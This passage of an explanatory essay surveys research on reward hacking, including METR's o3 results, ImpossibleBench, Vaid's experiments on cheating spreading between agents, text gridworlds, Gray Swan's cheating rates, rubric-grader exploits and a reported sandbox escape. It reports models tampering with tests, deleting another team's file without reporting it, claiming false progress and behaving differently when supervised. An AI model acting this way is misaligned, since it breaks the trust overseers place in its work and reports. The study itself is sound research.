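One hope is that precise checks will become possible for more kinds of work. Another is that capable models will make errors in the reward harmless because they understand what people mean. Unlike the boat-racing agent, a current language model can explain what a race is for. It can also read its instructions, whereas the robot that met lava had only Alice's formula. Someone who asks a colleague to make the tests pass doesn't have to add that deleting the tests is not allowed. If models understand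 requests equally well, designers may no longer need to anticipate every loophole.

Training reinforces whatever passes the automatic check. It is reasonable to expect a more capable model to understand the task better, but it may also find more ways to pass the check without doing the task.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gave early evidence that knowing what the user wants isn't enough to prevent cheating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was testing them on software development and AI research tasks. It had tried the tasks on people and other models to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult. Even so, the newest models tried to raise their scores by changing the tests or scoring code, or by getting hold of an existing solution, and often succeeded.

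OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on one set of mainly software tasks, but in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks. METR thought the difference arose because the model could see all the code that would score it in the research tasks. When asked ten times afterwards whether its behaviour had matched the user's intentions, o3 answered no every time.

Other models seem less clear about what counts as cheating. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting short cuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby data. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that in 72% of reward hacking episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often regard exploits as legitimate problem-solving. The UK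 AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Better understanding might help a model that doesn't recognise a short cut as a violation, but o3 apparently recognised that it was cheating and did so anyway.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

People can disagree about whether a shortcut counts as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, avoids this question by making honest success impossible. Each problem includes a test that contradicts the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for the sum of two numbers while a test expects 2 and 2 to make 5. Correct code fails that test, so a model can pass every test only by departing from the instructions. GPT-5 passed this way 76% of the time on one set of problems from real software projects.

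One objection is that a model might reasonably trust the test over the instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used problems from this benchmark with less ambiguous rules. The rules forbade agents to change the tests or write special cases for them, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated.

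Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' code. In most conditions, an automatic label marked each submission as accepted or not, based only on whether it passed the visible tests. The rates below come from separate experiments, all with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
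| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and, in nearly every case, rejected | 34% |

Agents cheated more often when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, even with no example to copy. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 given an empty record and no such sentence. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. A teammate's cheat also shows them a method that works, which could explain why many agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

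A faulty check can therefore affect more than the attempt it scores wrongly, because other agents who see the result may take it as guidance on what counts as success. Warnings from honest teammates helped much less when the record showed an earlier cheat as accepted. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in a team chat, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the earlier cheat had no label. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see.

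Cheating carried over to some new problems. In a second task within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

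The results also depended on the model. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Most of the experiments used a single model and began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, so they don't show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary use. They also involved no training, so they didn't test how a model's reward affects its readiness to cheat.

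### Grid worlds for language models

AI companies keep most of their training methods private, so outsiders can't easily test what rewards do to the largest models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, instead used small games that they could run many times. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 collection, into text. Some of these games have an observed reward, which training can use, and a separate hidden reward that measures what the designer wants.

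The experiments started with four language models that had not been trained on the games. The prompt showed the grid and the possible moves but didn't explain the aim or the rewards. The table gives the average results for two of the models.

| Game | GPT-5-mini, observed | GPT-5-mini, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, observed | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
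| Tomato Watering | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Boat Race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In Absent Supervisor, reaching the goal earns 50 points and each move costs 1. A supervisor is present in half the runs, and taking a shortcut then costs another 30. The hidden reward subtracts the 30 in every run. An agent that always took a six-move shortcut would average an observed reward of 29 and a hidden reward of 14, close to GPT-5-mini's result. In Tomato Watering, an agent can make every tomato look watered without watering it. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off one arrow tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

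A model that doesn't know the aim of a game can fail without trying to cheat, and it can also succeed by accident. In a game about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it mistook the tile that switches it off for an object to collect. To test the effect of unclear instructions, Çağatan and Zhao told another version of the model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, still less than half of what the Thinking version achieved without being told. Clearer instructions and a better reasoner both helped, so this part of the study gives some support to the hope that understanding the aim reduces the problem.

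Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models scored poorly on both the observed and hidden rewards, with no comparable gap between the two. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to go back and forth over one tile, which earned about 22 points of observed reward and close to 0 of hidden reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned 24 points of observed reward by completing laps, so the observed reward didn't favour going back and forth. The smaller models found that behaviour at once, and training reinforced it before they had tried a full lap.

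Training in Absent Supervisor improved the larger models' hidden reward but opened a gap between observed and hidden reward. Two of three runs with 7 billion parameters ended at about 25 observed and 10 hidden, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25 before its training was complete. An agent that always took the short cut couldn't average 40, because it would receive the 30-point penalty half the time. The larger model's figures fit an agent that takes the safe route when the supervisor is present and the short cut otherwise. Its hidden score is higher, but the game was designed to expose this dependence on supervision.

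These problems persisted when the training gave separate credit for each move, let the model see more of its past moves, or prompted it to explore. With the prompt to explore, the model took longer to settle on the shortcut but still did. Rewarding more varied output either made no difference or made the output incoherent.

Even an exact reward didn't always work. In Island Navigation, where the observed and hidden rewards are the same, most of the models learned to walk into the water. Each move lost 1 point, so drowning, which ended the game, scored better than wandering without finding the goal. One training run with the largest model learned to reach the goal. Training also worked well in a game where the position of the lava changes. The games are tiny and the models are small by current standards, and Çağatan and Zhao have yet to show that the results transfer to agents that write code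 or use tools.

### How much current models differ

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

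| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

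The four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the ranking may be due to chance, but chance can't explain the difference between the top and the bottom. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

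Capability doesn't seem to determine how often a model cheats. AISI found that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend as capability rose. It concluded that how a developer trains a model, including its alignment training, makes a substantial difference. Gray Swan's figures fit this, because models from the same company can have very different rates.

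The rates also depend heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without instructions about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. If a developer had used passing as the reward, 37% of the reward would have gone to cheating. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models the prompt increased cheating in some cases.

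### Rubrics for work that no program can check

A program can't easily check whether medical advice is sensible or a report is well argued. For such work, developers often have a second language model mark the answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care and 2 for asking about medication, and subtracts 3 for stating a false dose. An answer that advises emergency care but states a false dose and doesn't ask about medication gets 2 of the 7 available points, or a reward of 0.29.

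A rubric shows the designer's priorities and breaks a difficult judgement into easier ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions. On a benchmark of health conversations, their best method scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than training on a single overall mark from a model. The gain is substantial, but the benchmark also uses a model to mark answers against rubrics, so it may miss the same faults as the training reward.

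The grader remains a proxy that training can exploit. *Rubric Dropout* found the same rise and fall in the gold score that Gao and colleagues had reported with learned reward models. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, describes a cruder failure with a grader that compared answers with a reference. The model being trained stopped solving problems and produced only a short opening phrase, which the grader often marked as correct. Developers can retrain a grader to reject such answers once they notice them.

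A more careful grader won't help if the evidence it needs lies outside the text it reads. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent make repeated changes in an open-ended task and measured the real effect with simulated users hidden from the agent. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes made no difference or made things worse. A strong model judge read the full work, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

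On another task, where anyone could verify success from the work itself, the same judge accepted no false improvements. Park and Choi conclude that access to real outcomes matters more than the quality of the judge. Their study was a small pilot, and the judge decided which changes to keep but didn't train the agent, but the same limit would apply to a rubric used as a reward. A criterion such as "users will find this page easier to use" requires the grader to predict an outcome, which Silver and Sutton called prejudgement. Splitting that prediction into ten criteria doesn't provide the missing measurements of the outcome.

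### How much reassurance low rates give

An optimist can point to models that cheat in about 1% of runs, and to newer models that cheat much less than older ones from the same company. These results would be hard to explain if training on imperfect checks made cheating unavoidable. They suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating by improving their tasks and training, even if the checks never become perfect.

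However, a cheating rate that is low in use can still matter in training. Suppose a model cheats in 0.8% of attempts and makes 64 attempts at a task that it can't solve honestly. The chance that at least one attempt is a cheat is about 40%. If a cheat passes the check, only cheating earns a reward on that task, so training reinforces it. To keep the rate low, a developer therefore has to keep finding faulty tasks. As tasks get harder, honest successes become rarer, and cheats make up a larger share of the rewarded attempts.

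The measured rates also cover only cheating that somebody can identify. *ImpossibleBench* can count every case because it makes honest success impossible, but nobody can build such a test for a business strategy or a legal argument. AISI considers successful cheating especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, such as in AI safety research. A low rate on tasks with reliable checks is reassuring about other work only if models that are honest on those tasks are also honest elsewhere. Some experiments have found that cheating generalises to wider misbehaviour, so honesty might generalise too, but the benchmarks described here don't measure that.

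The rate of cheating also doesn't measure how much damage each case does. AISI warns that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.
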